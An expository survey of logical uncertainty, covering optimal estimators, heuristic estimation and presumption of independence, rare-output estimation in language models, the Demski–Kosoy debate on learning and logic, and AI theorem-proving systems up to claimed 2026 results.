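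The last rule also gives meaning to some false suppositions. For example, given a number that ends in 9 and is the product of two large primes, one can ask how likely the smaller prime is to have 4 as its second-last digit if both primes end in 3. The primes might in fact end in 1 and 9. Kosoy proves that such questions have a definite answer, up to small errors on average, as long as no fast program can come close to ruling out the supposition. The estimate can be checked against many similar numbers for which the supposition is true, whereas a mathematician who supposes that P = NP has no other case to check against.

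We can sometimes find an optimal estimator by learning. Suppose a fast program can produce random questions with their answers, or with estimates of the answers that are right on average. We run every program up to a certain length on these examples, choose the one with the smallest total error, and use it on a new question. Kosoy proves that this method is optimal under a somewhat looser limit on ε. This is ordinary statistical learning with programs as the hypotheses, and it doesn't need theorems or rules for "and" and "or".

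### A single conjecture

The weak point is the distribution over questions. Nobody draws conjectures at random, and Goldbach's conjecture is one question.

An optimal estimator may not exist even for digits of pi. Let the question of size k be whether the 10ᵏth digit is odd, so that there is one question of each size. "Always say odd" and "always say even" are both fast programs, and at every size one of them has an error of zero. An optimal estimator's error can't exceed either program's by more than a negligible amount, so it must be nearly zero at every size. If no fast program can compute these digits, no optimal estimator exists, so always estimating 1/2 isn't optimal either. Kosoy shows that the same is true whenever the answer depends only on the size of the question.

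A logical inductor can handle the same digits because a trader who always buys "odd" loses about as often as it wins. We could similarly repair Kosoy's definition by averaging the error over many sizes. But we would then be treating different digits as members of one family, and with a single conjecture there is nothing to average over. In *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, MacFie (2017) says that we cannot meaningfully talk about the uncertainty of a problem with only one input, because one of two trivial programs, "print true" and "print false", solves it perfectly.

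MacFie treats a probability as a fair betting price and judges a method of assigning probabilities by its average score. Judging by the worst score would be pointless, since no method could beat assigning 1/2 to everything unless it solved the problem exactly. MacFie suggests averaging over the distribution of questions that come up in practice.

Choosing the questions involves personal judgement. Kurt Gödel discussed the claim that, for every n, at least one digit of pi between the nth and the n²th is not zero, and held that its probability approaches 1 as we check larger n. The logician George Boolos asked how far we would have to check for the probability to exceed 0.999. According to MacFie, the answer depends on which class of problems we put the claim in. We might group it with similar claims about other constants, or with claims about pi that once looked equally safe, and the two classes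 could give different answers.

Empirical forecasters have the same difficulty. Nobody draws next year's election from a distribution either, and a forecaster has to decide whether to compare it with all past elections, recent ones, or those held during a recession. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. So the objection works against any claim that a conjecture has a single correct probability, but it doesn't separate logical from empirical uncertainty. The exact choice of distribution also matters less than it seems. Kosoy proves that an optimal estimator remains optimal if a fast rule gives some questions more weight, as long as these questions are not too rare. For example, a good estimator for all licence plates is also good for plates that end in 9.

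Unlike a bet on an election, a bet on a mathematical claim may never be settled. Kosoy points out that a bet on whether 7614829 is prime can be settled in a known amount of time, while a bet that no odd number is perfect (equal to the sum of its smaller divisors) might never be. She leaves open whether claims of the second sort have meaningful probabilities.

An opponent who selects the questions also has an advantage. In MacFie's market, a seller sets a price for every question of a given length, and a buyer chooses how much of each to buy or sell, like the Gambler in de Finetti's game. MacFie cites a result about questions of whether some assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. If P ≠ NP, then for any seller who sets prices with a fast program, some fast buyer finds badly priced questions and gains more than a fixed amount at infinitely many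 lengths. Good average scores therefore don't protect a seller from someone who selects the questions, just as coherent beliefs didn't protect Demski's mathematician from the troll.

### Structure that takes time to find

Squared error measures how well a program predicts but not how much it has learned. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi et al., 2026) measures both, using the shortest description of the data that an observer with limited time can use. That description consists of a model and whatever the model fails to predict. The length of the model is the data's epiplexity, and the length of the rest is its time-bounded entropy.

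Suppose a program starts from a secret string, applies a suitable one-way function again and again, and prints a hard-core bit each time. An observer with unlimited time could describe a million of these bits briefly by giving the program and the secret. An observer with limited time can do no better than list all million, so for this observer the data are almost entirely entropy. The order of the data matters too. A fast program can predict the second entry from the first if a list gives each x followed by f(x), but not if it gives f(x) followed by x, even though classical information theory assigns the two lists the same amount of information.

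This fits the unified view, because the same data can be structured for one observer and random for another who has less time. But Finzi and colleagues caution that epiplexity does not show whether the structure is useful for a particular task.

### Presuming independence

The predictors described so far learn about a function from its outputs. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, want to make estimates by reading the function itself. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) defines a heuristic estimator as a program that takes a quantity and a set of arguments about it and outputs a best guess. The estimator must give a guess before it has any arguments, and later arguments can always change that guess.

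Suppose A and B are bits that come from two long computations. Nobody has run either, and each bit seems equally likely to be 0 or 1. The product A × B is 1 only if both are 1. With no reason to think the bits are related, the estimator treats them as independent and multiplies their probabilities. Then somebody studies the two programs and finds a connection:

| What the arguments show | Estimated chance that A × B = 1 |
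|---|---|
| Nothing about how A and B are related | 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 |
| A and B are always equal | 1/2 |
| A and B are always different | 0 |

In the second row A × B is simply A. The estimate doubled although nobody ran either computation.

A more cautious rule would use only what we can prove. At first we can prove only that A × B is 0 or 1, so this rule might choose the midpoint, 1/2, which gives "both are 1" a probability of 1/2. But it would also give 1/2 to "A is 1 and B is 0", to "A is 0 and B is 1", and to "both are 0". The four probabilities would add up to 2, but they should add up to 1 because exactly one of the four cases is true.

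The same method estimates the number of twin prime pairs below N. A number near N has about a 1/ln N chance of being prime. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, there would be about N/(ln N)² pairs. They are not quite independent, because if x is an odd prime then x + 2 is also odd, which makes it more likely to be prime. Together, the known corrections raise the estimate by about 30%. The estimated number of pairs grows without limit as N increases, so the estimator gives the twin prime conjecture a probability of 1.

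The argument would work equally well for x and x + 1, until somebody noticed that one of them must be even and the estimate fell from 1 to 0. Christiano and colleagues say that their probabilities allow for bad luck but not for an overlooked connection like this one. So nobody should bet at the odds implied by an estimate of 1. A bettor also has to judge how often such arguments miss something, and the obvious way to do that is from experience with earlier ones.

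That experience is mixed. In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solution in positive whole numbers. The presumption of independence predicts infinitely many solutions, very thinly spread. The smallest, which a computer search found in 1988, is

95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴.

Testing smaller numbers would have produced only misleading evidence for Euler's conjecture, while the argument from structure correctly predicted counterexamples. The same argument predicts solutions of a³ + b³ = c³, but there are none. It fails there because it treats the cases as independent. They are far from independent, since each solution would generate others by a formula that is hard to spot. Testing numbers up to a million finds no solutions where the argument predicts about three, which should have raised doubts about it.

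Christiano and colleagues argue that existing theories of logical uncertainty leave out this kind of reasoning. A logical inductor would not assign the twin prime conjecture a higher probability when shown the argument. It would start to give weight to such arguments only after they had led to accurate predictions in other cases.

They have no complete theory to replace it. They list six properties that a good estimator should have, such as giving the same answer whatever the order of the arguments, but know of no estimator that has all six. Their best attempt sometimes gives "probabilities" below 0 or above 1. A valid argument can also make an estimate worse. Suppose A, B and C are each 1 or −1, and their sum is estimated to be 0. A proof that A is 1 raises the estimate to 1, but if B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1. Someone who chooses which proofs to show can usually exploit this.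 *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors, much as fast programs cannot predict an optimal estimator's errors.

### What a sample assumes

Suppose a program takes n bits as input and outputs 0 or 1, and a rough argument suggests that it almost always outputs 0. We run it on a hundred inputs and get 1 every time. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, which describes the centre's work in 2025, compares two ways to estimate the average output. Sampling gives an estimate of 1. An estimator that uses only structural arguments should give 100/2ⁿ, because the hundred inputs are known to produce 1 but there is no known structural reason for the others to do the same.

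For most purposes the sampler's answer is better, and Christiano and colleagues agree that enough examples should override an argument. But the sampler has assumed that the hundred inputs are representative and has learned nothing about why the program outputs 1. The estimate would be the same if the program's code were obfuscated without changing its outputs.

Reasoning from a function's structure has a clear advantage over sampling when an event is very rare. For example, SHA-256 scrambles data into 256 bits. If those bits behave like independent coin tosses, a random input gives all zeros with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶, and it would take about 2²⁵⁶ samples to distinguish this from 2⁻⁵¹². *Competing with sampling* gives a simpler example, an alarm that goes off only if three independent conditions hold, each with a chance of one in a million. Sampling the alarm directly would take about 10¹⁸ runs.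 Someone who knows the conditions are independent can estimate their separate chances with about three million runs in total, then multiply them.

### Rare outputs of language models

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested whether this advantage appears in real networks. They used three small language models, with one, two and four layers. The task was to estimate how often a model would predict a particular next token (a word or part of a word) when given random text from one of eight sources, such as strings of Spanish words or fragments of computer code. For every model and source, they chose 256 tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

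Each method could run the model 65,536 times, so plain sampling would almost always produce no occurrences of the token and give an estimate of 0. To approximate the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model about 4.3 billion times on each source. Even this gives only about four occurrences of the rarest tokens, so the values for those tokens are rough.

The paper compares importance sampling with structural methods. Importance sampling looks for inputs that produce the token, samples mostly from those, and then corrects for oversampling them. The main structural method works on the list of 512 numbers from which the model calculates its prediction for each run. It splits each list into two parts that are uncorrelated across the samples and assumes they are independent. It can then combine the first part from any run with the second part from any other, which turns 65,536 runs into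 about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p by the loss

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

An estimate ten times too low receives a penalty of about 6.7, and one ten times too high receives about 1.4. On average, both versions of importance sampling beat the structural method, which beat plain sampling. A simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to the gap between the token's score and the highest score, was barely better than giving every token the same probability.

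The winning methods also used structure, so their success doesn't clearly count against the claim that structure carries information that samples don't. To find inputs that produce the token, they calculated how the token's score would change if each word of the input changed, which requires access to the inside of the network. The structural method also began with samples. The experiment shows that looking inside the network helps, and that in these models looking for examples helped more than presuming independence. Wu and Hilton note that the search would fail completely on SHA-256, where nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output.

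A follow-up, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), reports that the search often finds no example for the rarest tokens, and that the structural method tends to overestimate because uncorrelated parts need not be independent. Suppose X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal chances and Y is X². They are uncorrelated, but treating them as independent gives "X is 1 and Y is 0" a chance of 1/9, when it can never happen. The paper proposes breaking a rare event into a series of less rare ones. An event with a one-in-a-billion chance could be split into nine steps, each with a one-in-ten chance given the step before.

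### Competing with sampling

The Alignment Research Center has since made its claim more precise. According to its matching sampling principle, every network has a fairly short explanation of its structure, and a program can use this explanation to estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling could in the same time. The program must derive its estimate from the structure and not from a sample, but the centre has not yet formally defined this condition.

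*Competing with sampling* points out a flaw in the simplest version. The "explanation" could just state the average output, and the program could copy it. To prevent this, the centre gives the network a second input, called the context. The program has to estimate the average output for a random context, so one memorised number is not enough. MacFie found the same difficulty with a single conjecture, and the solution is again a distribution over questions, which is needed even when the program argues from structure.

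Because some facts have no explanation, the centre aims only to match sampling in the general case. Suppose a circuit has 100 input bits but only the first ten affect its output, and it happens to output 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The program can use an explanation to ignore the other 90 bits, but nothing explains why the figure is 49% and not 50%, so it has to run the combinations. If it has time for only 512 of them, its estimate will be slightly better than one from 512 random inputs.

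*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives a method that can beat sampling by a wide margin in networks with random weights. It estimates a network's average output without running the network on any inputs. For example, a single artificial neuron might receive a number from the standard bell curve and output that number if it is positive and 0 otherwise. A formula gives the average output as 1/√(2π), or about 0.3989, while an estimate from 10,000 samples would typically be off by about 0.006. For a whole network, the method calculates each neuron's average output, then how pairs of neurons vary together and, for more accuracy, the same kind of statistic for larger groups. It carries these figures from one layer to the next. Ignoring groups beyond a certain size is a version of the presumption of independence.

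Wu and colleagues prove that for a network of fixed depth with n neurons in each layer, where the neurons compute polynomials, their method reaches a given high accuracy n times faster than sampling, up to a constant factor. In experiments with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it was in some cases more than 100 times as efficient as sampling, and its advantage grew as the events became rarer. This is the strongest evidence so far that a function's structure can provide information that a feasible number of samples does not. But there is little reason to expect neurons with random weights to be related, so the presumption of independence should work unusually well for them. Training creates relations between neurons, and the result does not yet extend to large trained networks. The Alignment Research Center has opened a public contest to improve the algorithms for networks with random weights.

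A defender of the unified view can accept all of this. Kosoy's learning method tries every short program, including any that read a function's code, multiply probabilities and correct for correlations. If such a program predicts well on solved examples, the method will choose it and can then apply it to an event with probability 10⁻¹⁸. The examples can't show whether the program still works on such rare events, since none of them will include one. The learner has to extrapolate from more common events, and so does anyone who trusts a heuristic argument because earlier ones succeeded.

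The presumption of independence also applies to empirical questions. An insurer who thinks each of two distant houses has a one in a thousand chance of burning down this year will put the chance of losing both at one in a million, even without any record of double fires. If the insurer then learns that the same gas main supplies both houses, the insurer will raise the estimate, even though neither house has burned.

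## Learning chess from its rules

Someone who has just read the rules of chess has all the information needed to play perfectly. A player about to move has a won position if some move leaves the opponent in a lost one, and a lost position if every move leaves the opponent in a won one. Working back from the checkmates would show whether each position is won, lost or drawn, but nobody has the computing time to do this for the whole game. The beginner's uncertainty is therefore logical, like a codebreaker's uncertainty about a hard-core bit. Unlike the codebreaker, the beginner can make a lot of progress by thinking.

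In a smaller game, two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a pile of 21, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A player facing four counters loses, because every move leaves one, two or three, which the opponent can take at once. A player facing five, six or seven can leave four and win. A player facing eight therefore loses, as does a player facing any other multiple of four, so the first player should take one counter and leave 20. Somebody could work this out from the rules with a pencil in a few minutes, but might need dozens of games to learn it from wins and losses alone.

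In 2019 Abram Demski and Vanessa Kosoy debated online whether sufficiently advanced agents would use logic, and chess was one of their test cases. Both wanted a theory of learning, but they disagreed about whether a theory that judges agents only by their rewards could explain what a chess beginner gains by thinking.

### Reward, prediction and logic

Demski started by asking why an agent that wants reward (task A) would need to predict its observations (task B), when it could simply try out strategies and favour the ones that earn the most. Prediction still seems central to intelligence. Somebody who watches a hundred games of chess learns a good deal, because they can test a guess about every move, whereas a player who learns only from rewards gets one result per game. It therefore helps to judge hypotheses partly by how well they predict, even though the agent ultimately wants reward.

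Demski saw a weakness in this argument. A strategy could make predictions internally and use them to choose its actions, so a theory that required predictions might add only a better set of strategies to start from. Demski thought that, if so, the usual reward-based theory was at fault, because any sufficiently intelligent agent seems likely to learn by predicting.

Logic could then be task C, another proxy. An agent might make up mathematical puzzles to strengthen its reasoning, much as children learn from imaginative play. Demski would not limit the puzzles to computations that are sure to finish, because that would exclude some useful ones. Demski would also include loosely defined scenarios closer to everyday life.

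Demski inferred how agents learn from what they get right on the first attempt. An agent that acts well in a situation it has only watched has presumably learned by watching, and one that plays chess well soon after learning the rules has presumably learned from imagined games. Demski did not turn this into a precise conjecture, and said that "on the first try" was not meant as a formal requirement.

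Demski added a condition that came from Jack Gallagher. A theorist may analyse a decision as one of a long sequence, because a learner's quality only shows over time, but the agent should not be given the sequence. It has to work out for itself which imagined cases resemble the one it faces. A designer who makes a chess program play against itself has already chosen those cases for it. Demski wanted the agent's own way of thinking to produce the practice games.

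### What a regret bound has to count

Kosoy thought Demski was speculating about what happens inside an agent. She preferred to describe what the agent achieves, using a regret bound, which is a guaranteed limit on how far its total reward can fall short of the best policy's. Suppose an agent moves first in 100 games of the counter game against an opponent who never makes a mistake, and earns $1 for each win. The best policy earns $100. An agent that loses 30 games while experimenting and wins the rest has a regret of $30.

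This kind of theory already uses prediction. The algorithms for which Kosoy proves regret bounds use posterior sampling. The agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, and then updates the probabilities on what it has observed. Hypotheses that predict badly lose probability, so the agent acts on them less often. Kosoy could therefore show how prediction leads to reward. She knew of no comparable model for logic, though she said she would be very interested to be proved wrong. She wanted to know exactly what advantage an agent would gain from making up puzzles, but she did not reject the idea.

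Kosoy was more sceptical about formal proof. She did not believe it would lead to anything tractable that a simpler approach without logic could not also provide, even though an agent might seem to need proofs to learn about programs it doesn't have time to run to the end. She also pointed out that an agent needs a training sequence to learn the rules of chess. If a theorist assumes that an agent knows something without saying how it could have learned it, the question that follows may make no sense. She makes the same complaint about the thought experiment called counterfactual mugging.

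A regret bound that ignores computing time cannot describe the beginner. An agent that knows the rules and can calculate without limit plays perfectly from the first game, so it has no regret and nothing to learn. If its computing time is limited, thinking can increase its reward. An agent that works through the game on paper the evening before the match has a regret of zero, while one that experiments during the match has a regret of $30. So a theory based on reward can measure what the beginner gains if it counts hours of thought as well as games, but it would still have to explain which thoughts were worth having.

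### Where the replies ended

Demski agreed that the agent needs a training sequence, which would teach it the rules, perhaps through a person's explanation, but would not contain enough games to make it a good player. Demski also denied that the agent needed logic to get answers about programs too long to run. It would practise ways of reasoning on programs that do finish, then apply them to harder ones. Kosoy saw merit in this idea and suggested capturing it with a learner that can run programs on an attached computer. She still saw no need for formal logic.

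Demski and Kosoy had a similar disagreement about games between agents that can read each other's source code. Demski's intuition was that such agents can treat a single game like a repeated one, because each can work out how the other would respond. Kosoy thought there was little reason to model this with agents that try to prove theorems about each other. She first proposed a population of learners that meet in pairs, see each other's code and learn from experience how to reason about it.

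She then described a game that needs no proofs. Each player submits a program, which receives the other program as input and must always have a current answer, "cooperate" or "defect". At each step there is a small chance that the run ends, and the current answers then count as the players' moves. One good program starts with "cooperate", simulates its opponent, and copies the simulation's answer. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, this simulation can discourage defection, as repeated play does in the ordinary version. Suppose the payoffs are 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 for defecting against a cooperator. If the run has a 1% chance of ending at each step and the copier takes five steps to switch to "defect" against a defector, the defector has about a 5% chance of getting 5 and a 95% chance of getting 1. Its average is about 1.2, less than the 3 it would have got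 by cooperating.

Demski and Kosoy disagreed about logical induction in the same way. Demski observed that people estimate the probability of arithmetical claims without much trouble, while formal models of this ability tend to need impossible amounts of computation. Demski still considered logical induction a large advance, because it explained what it means to conjecture well. Kosoy said it had moved her towards hypotheses that describe only part of the world, but she did not think the logic was the important part.

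Demski concluded that Kosoy had a fairly fixed notion of regret and wanted ideas that help prove bounds for it, whereas Demski was still looking for a notion of regret that captured reasoning. Kosoy disagreed, saying that she did both. But she still wanted to see how a new idea helps an agent do well, while Demski would accept one without that benefit if it explained something people evidently do.

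### Programs that play themselves

By the time of the debate, game-playing programs had provided some evidence. DeepMind's AlphaZero, announced in 2017, started from the rules of chess, Go and shogi and reached superhuman strength by playing millions of games against itself. The results of those games depended only on the rules and the program's own choices, so AlphaZero learned nothing about the outside world from them. This fits Demski's claim that an agent can replace experience with thought. But DeepMind had built the self-play into AlphaZero, so the program does not meet Gallagher's condition. It also needed far more games than any human player does.

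Later systems come closer to the beginner who has only read the rules. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind use a language model to translate a game's written rules and some sample games into a Python program. The program lists the legal moves in any position and calculates the result of each. A standard search method then explores continuations, spending more time on moves that have turned out well so far. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) points out that if the program states the rules correctly, the search can begin without further training. Thinking time is then the main limit on how well the system plays, as Demski wanted.

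Kosoy could answer that the language model had a very long training sequence, namely the text from which it learned to read rules and write code. Demski had already granted that an agent would need to know a lot about the world to understand an explanation of chess. Neither had to change their position much here, because the search contains no theorems and uses the rules only as a program.

### Practising on invented problems

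AlphaProof, another Google DeepMind system, learned to write formal proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*). At each point Lean shows what remains to be proved, and AlphaProof supplies a tactic, a short command that simplifies the goal or splits it into parts. Each tactic has a reward of −1, so shorter proofs score better.

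A neural network with three billion parameters suggests tactics and estimates how many more steps the longest branch of the proof will need. A search modelled on AlphaZero's uses both outputs to decide which lines to explore. The network first learned to predict text by training on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics. It then learned to imitate human proofs from about 300,000 examples, each pairing a proof state with the tactic a person used there.

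AlphaProof gained most of its skill from practice. Every chess game begins from the same position, but mathematics has no single starting point, so AlphaProof needed a large supply of statements to work on. A language model turned about a million ordinary-language problems into some 80 million statements in Lean. AlphaProof tried to prove some and disprove others, and learned from the attempts that succeeded. Mistranslations did no harm, because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove the resulting statements.

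For the hardest problems, AlphaProof generates simpler, more general or otherwise related versions of the problem and trains its network on them before returning to the original. This is very close to Demski's agent that makes up puzzles, and the advantage of this training can be measured, as Kosoy asked. The results below are for past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, excluding geometry, and from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. A TPU is one of Google's chips for machine learning.

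| Method and average computing time per problem | Olympiad | Putnam |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Practice on variants, 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Practice on variants, 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The longest practice used a thousand times as much computing time as the longest search, so the extra time may account for some of the improvement. But at the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems after two to three days of such practice on each. One was a problem that only five contestants solved.

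*Absolute Zero* (2025) comes closer to meeting Gallagher's condition. A single model invents the tasks and solves them, and a verifier checks its work. The training rewards tasks that are hard but still learnable. People designed this reward but did not supply the sequence of tasks.

None of this shows that logic is a good proxy for other tasks, because AlphaProof earns its reward by proving theorems. For AlphaProof, task C has become task A, whereas Kosoy questioned whether logic helps an agent earn other rewards. *G-Zero* (2026) offers some evidence about transfer, but mostly from other tasks to mathematics. Over 70% of its model's training examples were tasks with no checkable answer, such as writing and giving advice, and less than 19% were mathematics or code. The model's mathematics score rose by about three percentage points, while its score for general helpfulness barely changed.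 Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, raises the possibility that the ability to solve the hardest mathematical problems does not extend far beyond abstract subjects like mathematics and coding.

### The proofs of 2026

General-purpose models have since gone well beyond competition problems. Between July and September 2026, the computer scientist Dmitriy Traytel spent three weeks having Claude, Anthropic's model, formalise a recent result in financial mathematics. Traytel (2026), in *A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage*, reports that the prompt was little more than a request to formalise the paper, followed by encouragement to keep going. Traytel knew almost nothing about the subject. Claude worked with a live view of Isabelle, a proof assistant similar to Lean, and produced a finished proof of over 100,000 lines. In September an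 internal Anthropic model completed a Lean version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, as Xena's *FLT* (2026) reported. (Xena is a blog about doing mathematics in Lean.)

In both cases people had already found the proof. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a new proof, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of about six weeks of progress, which began with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October. Alpöge thought of combining two techniques that worked together in a toy setting, and steered the work towards a similar situation in the real problem. From there Claude supplied many of the decisive ideas and "far outpaced" Alpöge near the end. They also wrote the whole argument in 17 million lines of Lean.

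Demski had this kind of transfer in mind, from a case simple enough to understand to one that nobody could yet handle. We can't tell from the account how much of Claude's ability came from training with proof checkers, so the proof is weaker evidence than AlphaProof about what such feedback contributes to learning.

Proof checkers were essential for knowing that the proof was right. In the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), volunteers report confirming within a day that the code proves the standard statement of the hypothesis and that several independent checkers accept the proof. Two of those checkers have themselves been proved, assuming set theory, to be unable to accept a false proof. Work without such checks is less secure. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, about 45% of them with some Lean code. According to Xena's *…and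 the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), three of the papers without Lean code have been retracted because of a sign error.

### Confidence before a proof

A theory of logical uncertainty is supposed to specify how confident to be in a claim before a proof exists. Judging that is a different skill from finding proofs. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this judgment. They asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling, and to give a probability of success for each. They removed the conjectures that were already settled or had faulty statements, which left 87.

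The model's average stated probability of success was 0.617, but it settled only 9 of the 87, or about 10%. Its average squared error was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 0.5. In Garrabrant's market, a trader who used the model's prices to sell one share in each of the 87, paying $1 if the model succeeded, would have collected $53.67 and paid out $9. However, the model gave its probabilities before it could learn from any of the results, and a logical inductor may also set bad prices early on.

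The probabilities were still useful for choosing which conjectures to work on. The model settled 4 of the 17 conjectures to which it gave a probability of at least 0.75, but only 5 of the other 70, so an agent with time for 17 should choose those. By Kosoy's standard, the ranking matters more than the inflated probabilities, unless the agent also has to decide whether any of the conjectures is worth its time.

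Forecasts about the Riemann hypothesis erred in the other direction. Mowshowitz reports that shortly before the solution came, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected it in about 2035, and that Claude gave a 0.05% probability to a solution within a 40-day window. A single event is not enough to measure calibration. Mathematicians had long assumed, correctly, that the hypothesis was true, but the forecasts were wrong about when somebody would prove it.

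Khaitan and colleagues likewise measured confidence in reaching an answer, and a model could be sure it would settle a conjecture without knowing whether the conjecture is true. To measure confidence in truth, researchers would need conjectures that nobody had picked for being easy. For *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) drew 200 conjectures at random from recent preprints. OpenAI's models proposed counterexamples to 70 and proofs of 55, and another copy of the model reviewed these and accepted 84%. If they were all correct, more than half of the settled conjectures would be false as stated, which is a reason not to trust a new conjecture just because its author does. But some of the counterexamples rely on the conjecture leaving out conditions that its author probably took for granted, and the share of false conjectures may be different among the 75 left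 open. A random sample like this is a first step toward what MacFie wanted, which was to judge probabilities by their average score on the questions that come up in practice.

Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, found that the models of the time broke basic rules of probability when assigning probabilities to claims whose truth was not yet settled. Models have improved so much since then that the result may no longer hold.

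Arbital's *Learning and logic*, written before these systems existed, anticipated the difficulty. A learner can train only on statements that somebody can check, so its probabilities for the rest are reliable only if its skill carries over to them, which nobody can check. A bad probability for an unsettled conjecture may therefore never be discovered. AlphaProof largely avoids this problem, because a bad guess about how to prove something only wastes time and Lean rejects a faulty proof.

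The essay proposes using logical relations between sentences as feedback. One program, P, assigns probabilities to sentences, and another, A, earns a reward for finding inconsistencies. Suppose P assigns 0.7 to a conjecture, 0.2 to "the conjecture is true and this digit of pi is odd", and 0.3 to "the conjecture is true and the digit is not odd". The last two should add up to 0.7, not 0.5, so P receives a penalty even though nobody knows whether the conjecture is true.

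A can also catch subtler mistakes. Suppose P is sure that 0 has some property, and that if any number has it, the next one does too, but doubts that 1,000,000 has it. A asks about 500,000, then keeps halving the range where P's confidence drops. After about 20 questions, A finds two neighbouring numbers where P is less confident about the second than the first, which contradicts the rule P accepts.

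This training relies on logical relations where no answers are available, so it supports the separate view better than AlphaProof does. Its main problem is that P may spend its whole training on mistakes unrelated to the questions people care about, because no program can remove every inconsistency from its beliefs about arithmetic and A will always find more. The essay suggests several ways to steer A towards relevant questions but does not give a principled one.

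### What the checker contributes

Kosoy expected that formal proof would lead to nothing tractable, which no longer holds as a claim about what machines can do. She also thought that a learning algorithm could not be even slightly practical if its built-in knowledge of programs came close to the power to prove theorems about them in Peano arithmetic. Systems now routinely prove theorems in Lean, whose logic is much stronger than Peano arithmetic. The Arbital essay's remark that theorem provers lag far behind other machine learning is also out of date, although the essay correctly predicted that learned methods would beat hand-written rules of inference.

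However, Kosoy asked for a theory with guarantees, and the new systems do not provide one. AlphaProof, for example, has no known regret bound. If P ≠ NP, no fast program can find a proof of a given length whenever one exists, so any guarantee could cover only some kinds of statement. The results also do not settle whether logic adds anything that a simpler theory of learning would miss.

Defenders of the unified view can point out that AlphaProof learned through text prediction, rewards and search, which also work for other subjects, and that its designers used no theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical sentences. Defenders of the separate view can answer that without Lean, AlphaProof would have learned very little from the 80 million statements. Lean can also confirm claims that ordinary observation cannot. Testing even numbers will never establish Goldbach's conjecture, but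 if a proof exists, a checker can confirm the claim for all of them in a finite time.

But a proof checker is a program that finishes. An agent that can run programs could run a checker and learn to produce texts that the checker accepts, much as it might learn to win at chess. The agent would also need a reason to think that statements with accepted proofs are true. It could test many of them on particular numbers and find that they never fail, which would be ordinary learning from experience. AlphaProof did not have to discover that accepted proofs are reliable, because people had already chosen the axioms and built the checker.

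## An agent with a computer attached

During the 2019 debate with Demski, Kosoy suggested an agent that acts and observes like any other learner but can also use an attached computer to run any program for a limited time. She first called this Turing reinforcement learning, after the universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run every program. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* she renamed such learners metacognitive agents.

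The agent learns about programs the same way it learns about the world. When it runs a program and sees the output, it also updates its beliefs about other programs. Its hypotheses about the world can refer to programs, as in "the tide will rise as high as this program predicts". If the proposal works, one theory of learning covers both empirical and logical uncertainty.

Kosoy's original argument was about saving computing time. An ordinary learner has a fixed list of hypotheses, and its designer has to leave out any that are too slow to evaluate. An agent with a computer can keep a slow hypothesis and decide when evaluating it is worth the time.

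### A slow program and its fast equivalent

Kosoy illustrated the advantage with two programs, P1 and P2, that always give the same output. She gave no figures, so suppose that a machine shows a new number every hour, and one second later a lamp turns red or green. The agent earns $1 each time it names the colour in advance. Three hypotheses are true:

- **H1:** the lamp's colour is the output of P1 for the number shown. P1 is only 100 bits long, but it takes a minute to run.
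- **H2:** the lamp's colour is the output of P2 for the number shown. P2 is 10,000 bits long and runs in a millisecond.
- **M:** P1 and P2 give the same output for every number.

There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible programs of P1's length. If each wrong program mispredicts the lamp about half the time, each observation eliminates about half of the wrong programs that remain. The agent needs about 100 observations, or four days, to single out P1. Singling out P2 the same way would take about 10,000 observations, or 14 months.

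Knowing H1 alone doesn't earn the agent much, because P1 gives its answer 59 seconds too late. But between flashes, the agent can use the computer to run P1 on 60 numbers an hour. It learns as much about P2 from each run as from a flash of the lamp. After 10,000 runs, or about a week, the agent has identified P2 and learned M. H1 and M together imply H2, so from then on it runs P2 and earns $1 every hour. If it guessed at random for the first 11 days, it earned about $130 less than an agent that knew H2 from the start. For a learner without a computer, the difference would be about $5,000.

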